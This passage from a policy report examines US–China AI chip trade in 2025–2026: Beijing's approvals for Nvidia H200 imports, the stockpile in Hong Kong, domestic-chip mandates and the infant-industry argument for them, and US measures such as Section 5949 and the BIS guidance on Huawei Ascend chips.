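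In mid-September the CAC went further and told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, the *Financial Times* reported on September 17. Nvidia had designed the chip for China after the US government blocked the H20 in April, and gave it ordinary graphics memory to stay within US limits. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips and had started testing them with server makers.

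It is unclear how much business Nvidia lost because of the order. A day earlier, Reuters had reported that demand for the RTX Pro 6000D was weak because some large Chinese companies thought it too expensive for its performance. The *Financial Times* also reported that regulators had asked Chinese chipmakers to compare their products with Nvidia's, and had concluded that domestic chips were now as good as the ones Washington allowed Nvidia to sell to China. That conclusion was plausible for the RTX Pro 6000D, but it became much harder to defend three months later, when the United States offered the H200.

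### Customs officers look for Nvidia chips

On October 10, 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that China had sent teams of customs officers to its major ports to inspect chip shipments closely. The officers first looked for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, to see whether companies were obeying the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). They later widened the search to all advanced chips, including the more powerful Nvidia models that the United States bars from export to China and that smugglers bring in. In July, the newspaper had estimated that at least $1 billion worth of these banned chips had entered the country in three months.

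Until then Chinese authorities had largely tolerated this trade. Exporting the chips broke American law, but importing them was legal in China if the importer paid the duties. The port checks ended this tolerance in practice without a new law, since a long delay at the border is enough to put off most buyers. As a result, Chinese officers began to help enforce American export controls, though for their own reasons.

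Customs inspections affect only hardware that crosses the border. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre imports nothing, so customs officers cannot stop it from using them.

### The H200: a block, then approval with conditions

President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales put Beijing in a harder position, because Chinese companies badly wanted the chip. Reuters reported that by the end of the month they had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

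Chinese officials at first refused to let in Nvidia's H200 chips. Reuters reported on January 14, 2026 that the customs authorities had told customs agents, the firms that handle import paperwork, that H200s could not enter China. Officials had also called in technology companies the day before and told them not to buy the chip unless they had to. One of Reuters' sources considered this effectively a ban, though possibly a temporary one. The American technology publication *The Information* described a slightly looser policy, with purchases approved in special cases such as university research.

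China eased the block within two weeks. On January 23, Bloomberg reported that officials had told Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to prepare orders, and would encourage them to buy some domestic chips too. On January 28, Reuters reported that China had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by the same three companies. Two days later, it reported that the AI developer DeepSeek had also received approval, and that the NDRC was still working out the conditions attached to all four approvals. Companies can hardly place firm orders before the terms are final, and a month later Nvidia had still earned nothing from the H200 in China, Kress told investors, as quoted in Ma (2026), *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China*.

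The US government was also slow, and had licensed only a small number of chips by late February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In May, Reuters reported that the department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that no buyer had yet received a chip.

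On July 14 Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). A unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese companies had just joined the list of approved buyers. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reported that Kessler called the number of chips shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong "trivial". By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle to exports.

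That same month *The Information* reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half of what Reuters had reported in January. Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference, where weaker chips are less of a handicap than in training. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and had not given up on self-sufficiency.

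The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but Chinese regulators wanted most of those chips to stay outside the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong.

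### How a company gets permission

An H200 needs approval from both the American and Chinese governments before it can reach a data centre in mainland China. Nvidia applies for the American export licence, and the Chinese buyer applies for permission to import. Tom's Hardware names the NDRC as the agency that decides on each H200 purchase. But MIIT handled requests for a weaker Nvidia card in September 2026, and the January approvals reportedly came from the industry and commerce ministries, so the agencies either divide the work in a complicated way or have changed their roles over time.

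The buyer has to show that it needs the foreign chip. In December 2025, when regulators were still designing the system, the *Financial Times* reported that applicants would probably have to explain why domestic suppliers could not meet their needs. If ByteDance wanted 20,000 H200s to train a large model, for example, it could argue that Chinese chips are slower and that its engineers have built their training code around Nvidia's software. If it wanted the chips to answer users' questions in an app, officials would probably tell it to buy from Huawei.

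Officials can then approve the purchase, reject it, or approve it with conditions. News organisations have reported conditions that include buying fewer chips, buying domestic chips as well, using the foreign chips only for training, and installing them outside the mainland. State-funded data centres face separate rules. China has published neither the criteria nor a deadline for decisions, so an applicant cannot easily tell a refusal from a delay.

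No published rule sets a fine for buying an H200 without permission. The immediate risk is that customs holds the shipment, perhaps after the buyer has paid. A large internet company probably worries more about its standing with regulators, since it depends on them for licences, data security reviews and permission to list abroad. The CAC's treatment of DiDi in 2021 showed how quickly an offended regulator can act. A company that buys from an unofficial seller may also break American export law, and the Commerce Department could respond by cutting off its other American supplies.

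### The stockpile in Hong Kong

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November 2026, pending Beijing's approval to import them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). If Kessler's testimony was accurate, nearly all of these chips arrived within four months.

Hong Kong suits this purpose because it belongs to China but has its own customs border, so goods can enter it without passing mainland customs. American export rules have treated it as part of China since 2020. An H200 in a Hong Kong warehouse has therefore left the United States' control as a licensed export but has not yet reached mainland customs.

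It is less clear who owns the stockpile. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended in October. At $27,000 each, that would be about 90,000 chips, whereas a stockpile of 600,000 would sell for about $16 billion. If these figures are roughly right, Nvidia had not yet sold most of the chips and bore the risk that Beijing would never let them in.

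The size of the stockpile is easier to judge with the formula for training time. Nvidia's specification gives the H200 a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision. (Nvidia also advertises double that figure, but it assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip, which seldom holds in training.) Take a training run of 10^27 operations, 100 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and assume 40% utilisation:

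10^27 / (600,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 4.2 million seconds, or about 49 days

With fewer chips the same run takes proportionally longer.

| H200s used together | What the number represents | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One company's deliveries to the mainland | About 8 years |
| 100,000 | The most that US licences reportedly allow one company | About 290 days |
| 200,000 | The upper limit of China's reported ceiling for all companies | About 146 days |
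| 600,000 | The Hong Kong stockpile | About 49 days |

Nobody could run the stockpile as one machine today, because the chips are intended for competing companies and keeping 40% utilisation across 600,000 of them would be very difficult. They would also need about 75,000 servers, each drawing up to 10 kilowatts, or roughly 750 megawatts in total before cooling. Hong Kong's total electricity use averages about 5,000 megawatts, which supports Tom's Hardware's judgement that the city cannot power the chips Beijing wants to keep there. Still, the calculation shows how much computing power Beijing is holding back. A company with 10,000 H200s can train useful models but cannot finish a run of this size in a reasonable time, while one with 100,000 could finish it in under a year.

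Kress, then interim chief executive, announced the halt in shipments on November 17, 2026, and left Hopper sales to China out of Nvidia's forecast. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's refusal to admit large quantities is the obvious explanation, since there is little point in adding to a stockpile that nobody can use. American politics may also have contributed. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) noted that Nvidia's China business was under heightened scrutiny after the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive the week before and returned on November 23.

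The halt cost Nvidia little relative to its revenue. In August the company had forecast $108 billion for the quarter, assuming no data centre chip sales to China, so the $2.4 billion was about 2% on top of that forecast. Nvidia could therefore afford to wait for Beijing longer than the Chinese developers that needed the chips could.

### Prices on the unofficial market

Three people told Reuters that small numbers of H200s reached the mainland through intermediaries during 2026. By the end of October, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US government does not allow China to buy, cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices come from a single unnamed person, so they are only a rough guide.

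An official purchase would be far cheaper. In December 2025 Reuters put Nvidia's price for a set of eight H200s at about 1.5 million yuan. A complete server also contains processors, memory and network equipment, and memory has become scarce and expensive everywhere, but these can hardly account for most of the difference. If permission to import saves a company 3 million yuan per server, approval for 10,000 chips, enough for 1,250 servers, is worth nearly 4 billion yuan. This gives companies a strong reason to accept officials' conditions.

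The prices are also strong evidence that Chinese companies still want Nvidia chips and don't consider domestic ones good enough. Buyers would not pay three times last year's price for a chip that Huawei could replace. The effect of the port inspections is less clear. They probably made unofficial chips scarcer, but growing demand alone would also have raised prices.

### The RTX Pro 5500

In September 2026 Nvidia released the RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card for desktop workstations that complies with American export limits. It uses the Blackwell design but has less memory and moves data more slowly than a data centre chip. MIIT asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies how many they planned to buy, and signalled that it would approve the purchases, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026), which drew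 on *The Information*. Nvidia responded by blaming both outdated American export controls and "China's own limits on US imports".

This was almost the reverse of what had happened a year earlier, when the CAC told some of the same companies to drop the RTX Pro 6000D. The new card is also an Nvidia Blackwell product, so any general suspicion of Nvidia hardware should apply to it too. But Chinese companies had come to need more computing power than domestic chipmakers could supply.

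Orders grew quickly. On October 20, *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked for more than 3 million cards, worth $35 billion, and that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of those orders. In early November, Radar Digital (2026), in *Nvidia*, put total Chinese orders at about 6 million cards and expected only tens of thousands to arrive by early 2027. By December 2, orders had passed 10 million, and Nvidia planned to make 6 million cards over the next one to two years, according to *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026), a Korean article that also relied on *The Information*.

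These totals probably overstate what the companies will buy. At the expected price of $11,000 each, 10 million cards would cost $110 billion, more than Nvidia's worldwide revenue of $96 billion in the quarter that ended in July. Buyers who expect to receive a twentieth of what they request have reason to request more than they need. MIIT's approval also matters less while production limits purchases more than approval does.

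The cards can do some of the work of data centre chips. ByteDance and other companies found in early tests that large numbers of the cards, linked together, could train small models from scratch, 정 reported. Running many weak cards uses more electricity and costs more than running fewer strong ones, and the tests do not show that the method would work for the largest models. Companies are interested partly because a new American rule in November made it harder to rent Nvidia chips abroad by requiring licences for chips in many of the overseas data centres that serve them.

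As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Beijing had released the H200s in Hong Kong or that Nvidia had resumed shipments. Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance would move part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese chips. They may have trouble finding enough. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September that the company was limiting sales abroad because it could barely meet demand in China.

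## China's rules requiring domestic chips in data centres

China decides case by case whether private companies may import Nvidia chips, but it is stricter where public money is involved. In late 2025 officials told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and some local governments cut electricity bills for operators that did so. In 2026 planners began drafting plans for a national computing network that would get at least 80% of its technology from Chinese suppliers. Supporters of such measures usually argue that Chinese chipmakers need guaranteed customers to catch up with Nvidia, but Huawei's trouble meeting demand at home suggests that limited manufacturing capacity is holding the industry back more than a lack of customers.

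### The guidance for state-funded projects

On November 5, 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators had ordered new data centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Its two unnamed sources said the regulators had done so in the preceding weeks, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case about projects further along.

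A threshold of this kind makes some sense because changing the chips late in construction is expensive. Engineers plan a data centre's power supply, cooling and network around particular servers. But it isn't clear how officials measure completion. A project with a finished building and no servers might be half complete by floor space and 10% complete by spending, which leaves room for negotiation.

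The guidance could affect many private companies, because most Chinese data centres have received some state funding. Reuters found in government tenders that AI data centre projects had received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. The guidance stopped one private technology company's project in a north-western province, where the company had planned to use Nvidia chips, before construction began. Reuters' sources did not say which regulators had issued the guidance, and it was unclear whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces.

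In August, officials reportedly told data centre operators to get at least half of their chips from domestic makers (PC Gamer, *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*). Within about three months, the required share rose to 100% for new projects with public money.

### Cheaper electricity for users of domestic chips

Replacing Nvidia chips with Chinese ones usually raises a data centre's electricity use. Industry experts estimate that Chinese chips use 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20, according to TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption*. After several technology groups complained to regulators about the cost, local governments increased subsidies that cut energy bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted in Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025).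 Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered the subsidies but excluded facilities that used Nvidia's advanced chips, according to investingLive's *China offers big power subsidies to boost local AI chips* (2025).

Suppose the electricity for a job costs 100 yuan on an H20. If the experts' estimate refers to equal amounts of work, electricity for the same job costs 130 to 150 yuan on a Chinese chip. A 50% subsidy lowers this to between 65 and 75 yuan, which is less than the operator would pay with the H20.

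Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, though. A server with eight H200s draws up to 10 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. Green power in Inner Mongolia costs around 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). At that price, the electricity to run one H200 at full power for a year costs about 3,800 yuan ($560), while the chip costs about $27,000. Halving the bill would save roughly 1% of the chip's price each year. That could decide a close choice between an H20 and a Huawei Ascend, but a company would hardly give up an H200 for it.

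Huawei's system design makes cheap power more useful to it. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips, whereas Nvidia's comparable system links 72 stronger ones. Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, argues that Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and that the extra electricity they use matters little when the government covers the bill. But this method also requires more chips, which are harder for China to produce than electricity.

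### The plan for a national computing network

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC (the state planning agency) and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a network of data centres. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and the government hoped to link them by 2028. Huawei and other local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, according to Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds. Bloomberg's sources stressed that discussions were at an early stage and the details could change.

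Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already projected in January 2025 that investment would reach about 2 trillion yuan over five years. It also describes the amount as small, at roughly $60 billion a year against the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies were set to invest in 2026. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because data centres cost less to build in China and the plan leaves out spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

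China's leadership made the computing network official policy in April 2026, as one of six national infrastructure networks alongside water, electricity and others, according to Xinhua, the state news agency. On July 31 an NDRC spokesperson said investment in computing networks was expected to reach 4 trillion yuan for 2026 to 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). By September China had built more than 70 data links between major computing hubs and other regions. Neither Xinhua article mentions a quota for domestic chips. As of early December 2026, the only evidence for the 80% target appears to be Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

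If the government adopts the target, it would still leave room for Nvidia. A fifth of 2 trillion yuan is about $59 billion, which would buy more than 2 million H200s at $27,000 each if planners spent it all on them. The November 2025 guidance would bar these chips from new state-funded projects, and it is unclear how officials would reconcile it with the target.

Officials have also begun to certify domestic alternatives. Bloomberg reported that nine types of Chinese AI chip, including products from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads, passed a security review by a Chinese technology-security agency in May. Like the list of approved processors for government computers, the review gives cautious buyers certified products to choose from.

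### The infant-industry argument

Economists call the reasoning behind such rules the infant-industry argument. Alexander Hamilton made an early version of it for American manufacturers in 1791. A new producer may be worse than its foreign rivals mainly because it lacks practice, but if customers are free to choose, they buy the foreign product and the newcomer never gets the practice. Protection is supposed to break this circle. For AI chips the argument has five steps:

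1. The state guarantees demand. A chipmaker can plan a large production run even though most customers would still prefer Nvidia.
2. Sales bring in revenue, which pays for the next chip design and gives factories a reason to add production lines.
3. Factories gain experience. Engineers find the causes of defects, and more of the chips on each silicon wafer work.
4. Software improves, because thousands of engineers who have to use the chips report faults and write the missing tools.
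5. Dependence falls. Developers eventually choose domestic chips without compulsion, and a change in American export rules can no longer stop their work.

Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, expects stronger AI infrastructure to speed up the development of domestic hardware and software, and self-reliant data centres to lower the cost of adopting AI (Global Times, *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure*, 2026).

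The third step has a standard mathematical form, the learning curve:

cost of the Nth unit = cost of the first unit × N^(−b)

Here b measures how fast the producer learns. If b is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost per unit by about 20%. This favours newcomers, because a company that has made one million chips needs to make only another million to get that cut, while a company that has made ten million needs to make another ten million.

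John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that protecting an industry is worthwhile only if it can eventually survive without protection. The economist Charles Bastable later added that the eventual gains must exceed what customers lose in the meantime. In computing, the newcomer must also improve faster than a foreign leader that is still improving. Brazil failed to meet this condition when it reserved its market for small computers for domestic firms in the 1980s. Their machines quickly became better and cheaper but stayed behind foreign ones, so Brazilian businesses paid more for worse computers until the government ended the policy in the early 1990s.

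China has advantages that Brazil lacked. Its market is far larger, and at least eleven domestic chipmakers compete in it, so a protected firm that stops improving can lose customers to another Chinese firm. A more serious problem is that chipmakers improve as they make more chips, and a purchasing rule does not provide the machines and memory they need to do so.

### What AI developers have to give up

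While the domestic chip industry gains experience, AI developers have to use slower chips and do extra engineering work. Most of them write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which has accumulated many tested tools since 2007. To move a model to Ascend chips, engineers have to replace the small routines that do the heaviest calculations, reorganise how the chips exchange data, and check that training still produces the same results. An error may not appear until weeks into a training run.

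The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but persistent technical problems made the company return to Nvidia chips for training and keep Huawei's for inference. Huawei has done better. Its researchers said in May 2025 that they had trained a large language model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilisation, which is at the lower end of the normal range. But Huawei's engineers know the hardware better than any customer does, so other companies may well do worse at first.

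The formula for training time gives a rough idea of the penalty. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a peak speed of about 7.8 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision, against 9.9 × 10^14 for the H200. With 30% utilisation on the Ascend and 40% on the H200:

(9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) / (7.8 × 10^14 × 0.3) ≈ 1.7

A developer would need about 1.7 Ascends for each H200 to finish a training run in the same time. A company that can get enough Ascends can manage this. The handicap is much worse for a company limited to the same number of chips, because its training run would take about 1.7 times as long, while its American competitors are using newer chips than the H200.

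When Reuters broke the story, it warned that the guidance on state-funded projects could widen the gap in computing power between China and the United States. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) interpreted the rules as a sign that Beijing was willing to accept short-term losses for long-term independence. The government and the companies do not share these losses evenly. Local governments can refund part of the electricity bill, but developers still lose the months they spend moving their code to domestic chips.

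### Market shares and Huawei's output

Chinese chips have gained a large share of the home market. Chinese makers shipped 1.65 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025, 41% of the total, while Nvidia had 55%, according to research firm IDC's figures in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share fell to 34% and Huawei's reached 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026, in Chinese) gives the shipments and the smaller companies' shares.

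| Supplier | Shipments in 2025 | Share in 2025 | Share in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 2.2 million | 55% | 34% (678,000 chips) |
| Huawei | about 812,000 | about 20% | 28% (572,000 chips) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | about 265,000 | about 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 116,000 | about 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 116,000 | about 3% | 4% |

These shares count a weak inference card the same as a powerful training chip, so they are poor evidence of who supplies most of China's computing power. Li (2026) drew the same distinction in July in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. IDC's count of Nvidia chips is also hard to reconcile with other statements. IDC counted 678,000 in the first half of 2026, but Nvidia said in late 2025 that its share of the Chinese AI chip market was zero, and American officials still described H200 exports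 as minimal in July 2026. IDC did not say which products it counted or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300, which the United States does not let Nvidia sell to China. Smuggled chips and less powerful cards could explain part of the difference.

Growth in the overall market also looks weaker than the shares suggest. If 678,000 chips were 34% of the market, the half-year total was about 2 million, which matches the 2025 pace of 4 million a year. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 from the first half of 2025, while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000. Other Chinese makers also grew, but much of the Chinese industry's gain in share came from Nvidia's decline.

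Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei and other Chinese companies produce vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. IDC later counted about four times as many shipments. DIGITIMES (2026), a Taiwanese technology publication, forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, an increase of 136%. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's figure for all Chinese cards, probably because DIGITIMES excluded many of those cards as too weak. Differences this large would make it hard for outsiders to monitor China's computing power.

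Some of the chips Huawei sold used silicon made outside China. CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the chips' computing, for companies that secretly passed them on to Huawei. Each Ascend 910C contains two of these dies. Huawei could earn money and improve its software by selling the chips, but SMIC gained no experience from making them. Huawei's market share therefore overstates how far the third step of the infant-industry argument has progressed.

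### Factories and memory as the limit

SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print its finest patterns, so it has to repeat the printing step several times with older machines, and each repetition can introduce defects. If a wafer has room for 60 large chips and 40% of them work, it yields 24 usable chips. If experience raised that rate to 60%, the same machines would produce 36 per wafer. Experience can therefore increase output considerably, as the infant-industry argument predicts, but it cannot substitute for new machines forever.

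Chinese production of AI chips is also limited by the supply of memory. An AI accelerator needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the processor, and the best versions come from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The United States has restricted sales of this memory to China since December 2024, so a Chinese factory that makes more working processors may still lack the memory to turn them into accelerators. DIGITIMES lists unstable memory supply, low production yields and the dominance of Nvidia's CUDA software as the main obstacles for Chinese chipmakers, and expects them to have about 13% of the world market in 2026.

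Huawei's shortage of chips weakens the case for guaranteeing it more demand now. Because Huawei already sells every chip it can make, forcing another data centre to buy from it mostly changes which customers get chips. The rule may still help in the long run, because a factory owner is more likely to spend billions on new production lines if Beijing cannot easily let Nvidia back in. It also gives software engineers a reason to learn Huawei's tools. These benefits are plausible but would come slowly, while the rule burdens developers immediately.

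Buyers also still plan to use Nvidia chips when officials allow it, as shown by the suspended project in the north-west and the huge orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500. Chinese chips may already be good enough for much inference work, but the infant-industry argument succeeds only when these buyers choose them freely.

### Beijing's rules or Washington's controls

Tencent might move up to half of its 2027 budget for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives, and Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of theirs, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The immediate cause was the US government's November rule on renting Nvidia chips abroad, which China's import rules had never prevented companies from doing.

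There is a good case that American controls caused most of the longer shift too. Jensen Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. IDC puts its share at 55% in 2025, and Beijing began discouraging purchases only in the middle of that year. The two figures may measure different things, but the drop is large. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* argues that American policy, though meant to constrain China, spurred investment and innovation in its chip industry. On this view, Beijing's rules mostly reinforced a change that American controls had already made necessary.

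The opposing case starts from what Beijing did after Washington loosened its controls. The order to state-funded data centres became public only days after President Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and eased their trade dispute. In *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, took this as a sign that China intended to remove foreign components by choice. The Associated Press made a similar point in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), reporting that Beijing had switched to encouraging domestic chips by the time Trump agreed to sales of the H200.

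As of early December 2026, each side was right about different purchases, because the main obstacle depended on what a company wanted to buy and where it wanted to use it.

| What a Chinese company might want | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's best data centre chips | American export ban |
| H200s for its own data centre in mainland China | Beijing's purchase approval |
| H200s for a new state-funded data centre | Beijing's domestic-chip guidance |
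| Rented Nvidia chips in another country | American licence rule of November 2026 |
| RTX Pro 5500 cards | Nvidia's limited production |

Several of these cases apply to the 2027 budgets. A company that loses rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia could replace some of them with H200s from the Hong Kong stockpile if Beijing released it. Washington's new rule gave the three companies a reason to change their budgets, but they are turning to Huawei and its Chinese rivals partly because Beijing will not let them import enough H200s. Even if neither government imposed restrictions, they would probably buy some domestic chips for inference, if only to avoid depending on one supplier.

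Shifting budgets to domestic chips does not by itself increase their supply. Limited supply could slow AI development at Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, AsiaOne noted. If Huawei and its domestic rivals cannot raise production quickly in 2027, the three companies will get many of their additional chips by outbidding smaller Chinese companies.

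## Restrictions on Chinese chips in the United States and other importing countries

From December 2027, US law will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers. Since May 2025, the Commerce Department has warned companies around the world that using Huawei's Ascend chips may break American export law. The EU is negotiating powers to exclude risky suppliers from important sectors. Unlike most of China's restrictions on Nvidia, these measures are set out in published texts, so outsiders can check whom they bind and on what grounds.

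### Section 5949 and federal purchases

Congress passed Section 5949 in December 2022 as part of the defence act for fiscal 2023. It names SMIC, which makes processors for Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and the affiliates of all three, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table*. The secretaries of commerce and defence can add other companies with links to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the countries of concern listed in MeriTalk's *FAR Council Proposes Ban on Adversary-Linked Chips in Federal Contracts*.

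From December 23, 2027, federal agencies cannot buy an electronic product or service that includes a chip from one of these companies. For critical systems, the law also covers products that work with such a product. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a proposed rule from the agencies that write federal purchasing rules, gives the example of a ground station that controls a drone. If the drone contains one of these chips, the agency cannot buy the station, even if the station itself contains none.

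Huawei is not one of the three named companies, but the ban covers its AI chips if SMIC made them. An Ascend with processor dies from TSMC might fall outside the ban. This makes little practical difference, because American agencies do not use Ascends in their data centres. The law will mostly affect cheap chips in ordinary equipment, including power adapters. Suppliers will have to find out where the chips in their products come from, certify the result, and report any banned chip they discover later within 72 hours. The FAR Council estimates the total cost at about $1.9 billion over ten years, nearly all of it borne by businesses.

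Under the law, agencies can keep the equipment they already have and buy spare parts for it. Commercial products without an alternative source have an extra year, until December 2028. The head of an agency can also waive the ban for up to two years at a time if no compliant product is available at a reasonable price and the waiver would not harm national security. When Congress passed the law, it was unclear whether contractors would also have to stop using the chips in their own offices, according to National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips*. Under the proposed rule, contractors would certify only what they supply to the government.

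Section 5949 therefore applies to government purchases, not imports, so a private American company can still import a device that contains a SMIC chip. The FAR Council published its proposed rule on February 17, 2026 and took comments until April 20. In early December 2026, the bans were still a year from taking effect.

### The warning about Huawei's Ascend chips

On May 13, 2025 BIS, the agency that runs US export controls, warned companies about using advanced Chinese AI chips and named three of them, Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The warning has nothing to do with backdoors. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) argues instead that Huawei probably obtained the chips illegally, in four steps:

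1. Chinese companies design such chips with American software, or have them made on machines that depend on American technology. US export rules therefore probably apply to the chips, even if they never leave China.
2. Under those rules, the designer needs an American licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory needs one to send back the finished chips. The involvement of a blacklisted company such as Huawei can also trigger the need for a licence.
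3. Unless BIS granted these licences, somebody probably broke the law while designing or making the chip.
4. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item while knowing that it is connected with such a violation.

The last step depends on what the user knows. American export rules count awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge, and BIS used this phrase for the likelihood that the chips had needed a licence. A company that has read the guidance can therefore hardly claim not to know. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* describes the result as a presumption that applies to Americans and foreigners alike. A buyer can try to rebut it by asking the supplier to confirm that BIS authorised each transfer, but such confirmation is very unlikely to exist for an Ascend chip.

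BIS's legal theory has some factual support. TSMC made Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei, although American rules forbade this. For chips from SMIC, the argument relies on Chinese factories still depending on American equipment, which few people dispute.

The guidance governs the use of chips. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, notes that BIS addressed it to all persons and companies in the United States and abroad. Possible penalties include prison, fines and the loss of export privileges, and the only use BIS expressly tolerates is testing a chip to learn what it can do. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke American rules. It soon removed those words, but the guidance still covers users outside the United States.

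American officials can do little to punish a company that operates only in China and buys nothing from the United States. Large Chinese technology companies are more exposed because many still want Nvidia chips. If one builds a state-funded data centre, Beijing's guidance requires it to use domestic chips, and the most capable available may well be Ascends, which Washington tells it not to use. A foreign bank or carmaker with offices in both countries faces a similar problem. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry out the American measure.

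The document is a warning about existing law and has no expiry date. BIS described its list of three chips as illustrative, so the same presumption can apply to newer Ascend chips that are not on the list.

### A tariff on chips that leave the country again

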